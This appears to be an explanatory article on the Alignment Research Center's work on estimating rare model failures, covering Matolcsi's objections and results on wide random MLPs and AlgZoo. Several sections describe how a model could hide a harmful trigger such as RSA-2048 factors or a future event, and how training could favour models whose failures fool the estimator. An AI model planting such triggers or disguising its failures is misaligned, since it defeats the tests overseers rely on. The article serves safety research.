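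### Describing a suitable distribution

Matolcsi also expects the searcher's task to be very hard, because the searcher must describe a complicated distribution of realistic inputs and guess that the model might fail on some of them, without being able to identify a particular failure. Hilton's random details help only if the testers have already thought of the right kind of situation.

ARC's tail-risk post suggests taking the distribution of test inputs from whatever process a team of testers already follows. If a language model writes the test prompts, for example, its output probabilities define a distribution. The team could then estimate the chance that the process would produce a failure, even if it has not produced one yet. The team would not have to describe the distribution by hand, but the estimate would miss any failure that the process could never trigger.

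### Triggers lost in the noise

A failure triggered by the factors of RSA-2048 shows the most serious weakness. If testers included random 1,024-bit numbers in their prompts, each number would have about a 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ chance of being a factor. Even a perfect estimator would give a negligible risk, although the factors might appear in real use within a few decades.

Taking the logarithm of a tiny probability can help a search, as in the logistic model, but only if the estimate of that probability is accurate enough. Suppose the model also has ordinary failures with a total probability of 10⁻¹⁵. Removing the RSA trigger would lower the total by less than one part in 10²⁹². Any realistic error in the estimate would hide this difference, so training would get almost no signal to remove the trigger.

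Hilton's idea of describing a distribution by a property could help here. Testers could specify prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048, without knowing the factors, and ask what the model would do. But they would have to think of RSA-2048 first. A model planning to cause harm could choose a different unsolved puzzle, or a future event that only it expects. ARC acknowledges this and hopes to build estimators that understand future inputs as well as the model does. Matolcsi points out that this would require extracting a belief that the model has reason to hide, a problem ARC was already trying to solve. The ARC researcher who replied in the comments said that estimates getting "lost in the noise" was one of the objections that worried them most.

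### Models that fool the estimator

Training can lower an estimate without lowering the failure rate, just as a search can exploit a judge's mistakes. For example, suppose a model fails exactly when 20 checks all pass, and each check calculates the function h(x) twice and compares the results. Every check always passes, so the model always fails. But an estimator that treats the checks as independent coin flips would put the failure probability at 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Training to lower this estimate could therefore favour models whose failures are hidden in this way.

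A sufficiently disguised model might be impossible to analyse from its weights alone. Most cryptographers believe that *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of rewriting a program to hide how it works, is possible. To address this possibility, *A Mike's-Eye View* proposes watching the model throughout training and recording each new piece of structure as it appears. This record, called advice, would be given to the estimator. According to *Competing with sampling*, producing the advice could take about as much computation as training the model, which would double the total computation.

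Nobody yet knows how to produce this advice for a realistic model. ARC's researchers acknowledge in their overview that they don't fully understand even one non-trivial example. The advice also wouldn't prevent mistakes by the judge. ARC expects the judge to be a weaker but trusted model with more time to think, and a stronger model might find a harmful plan that this judge could never recognise.

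### Results on random networks

Matolcsi's biggest doubt is whether such estimates can work at all. Suppose ChatGPT is given ten random dictionary words, and we want to estimate the probability that it writes at least 100 words and ends with a particular threatening sentence. A reply could reach that ending in so many ways that Matolcsi can't see how anyone could estimate their combined probability. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, the methods closest to ARC's approach also did worse than importance sampling.

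ARC then turned to simpler networks and a more precise goal, the *matching sampling principle*. This is the conjecture that if random sampling can estimate some property of a network, a calculation based on the network's structure can estimate it at least as well with the same amount of computation. The calculation may need advice about the structure. Hilton gives the example of a planted trigger, which may be impossible to detect efficiently without advice about where it is.

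The main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies simple networks that have random weights and whose inputs follow bell curves. Its method extends layer-by-layer modelling by tracking *cumulants*, numbers that include the averages and correlations and also measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve. This helps to correct errors like the one in the ReLU example.

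For a network with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, they proved that their best method can reach a given accuracy with about n times less computation than sampling. The proof applies only to sufficiently wide networks with somewhat simplified neurons, and only when the required accuracy is high enough. They also ran the method on ordinary ReLU networks with 256 neurons in each of four hidden layers. In some cases it matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

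Wu and colleagues tested their method on rare events by estimating the probability that a value inside the network exceeded 3. The method used about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 inputs. With that many samples, random testing is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below about one in 5,700. Their method had an error of less than 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000, and it beat every other method they tried until the probability fell to about one in 57 million.

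These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method was often slower than sampling, though the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to unoptimised code. The method also did less well on deeper networks, and with eight hidden layers, its most detailed version was worse than sampling.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another small network. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the method became less accurate as training made the weights less random.

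The results show that reasoning from the weights can beat sampling on rare events, which partly answers Matolcsi's doubt. But a random network is untrained, so it can't contain a plan or trigger learned in training. In a trained network, some of the departures from a bell curve that the method ignores could matter, and the estimator would need information about which ones to track.

Even very small trained networks remain difficult to analyze from their structure. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. For most of the larger ones, including one with just 432 parameters, ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if an estimate based on the model's structure did as well as random sampling.

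Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals include explaining trained models automatically and answering questions about them that sampling can't answer. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
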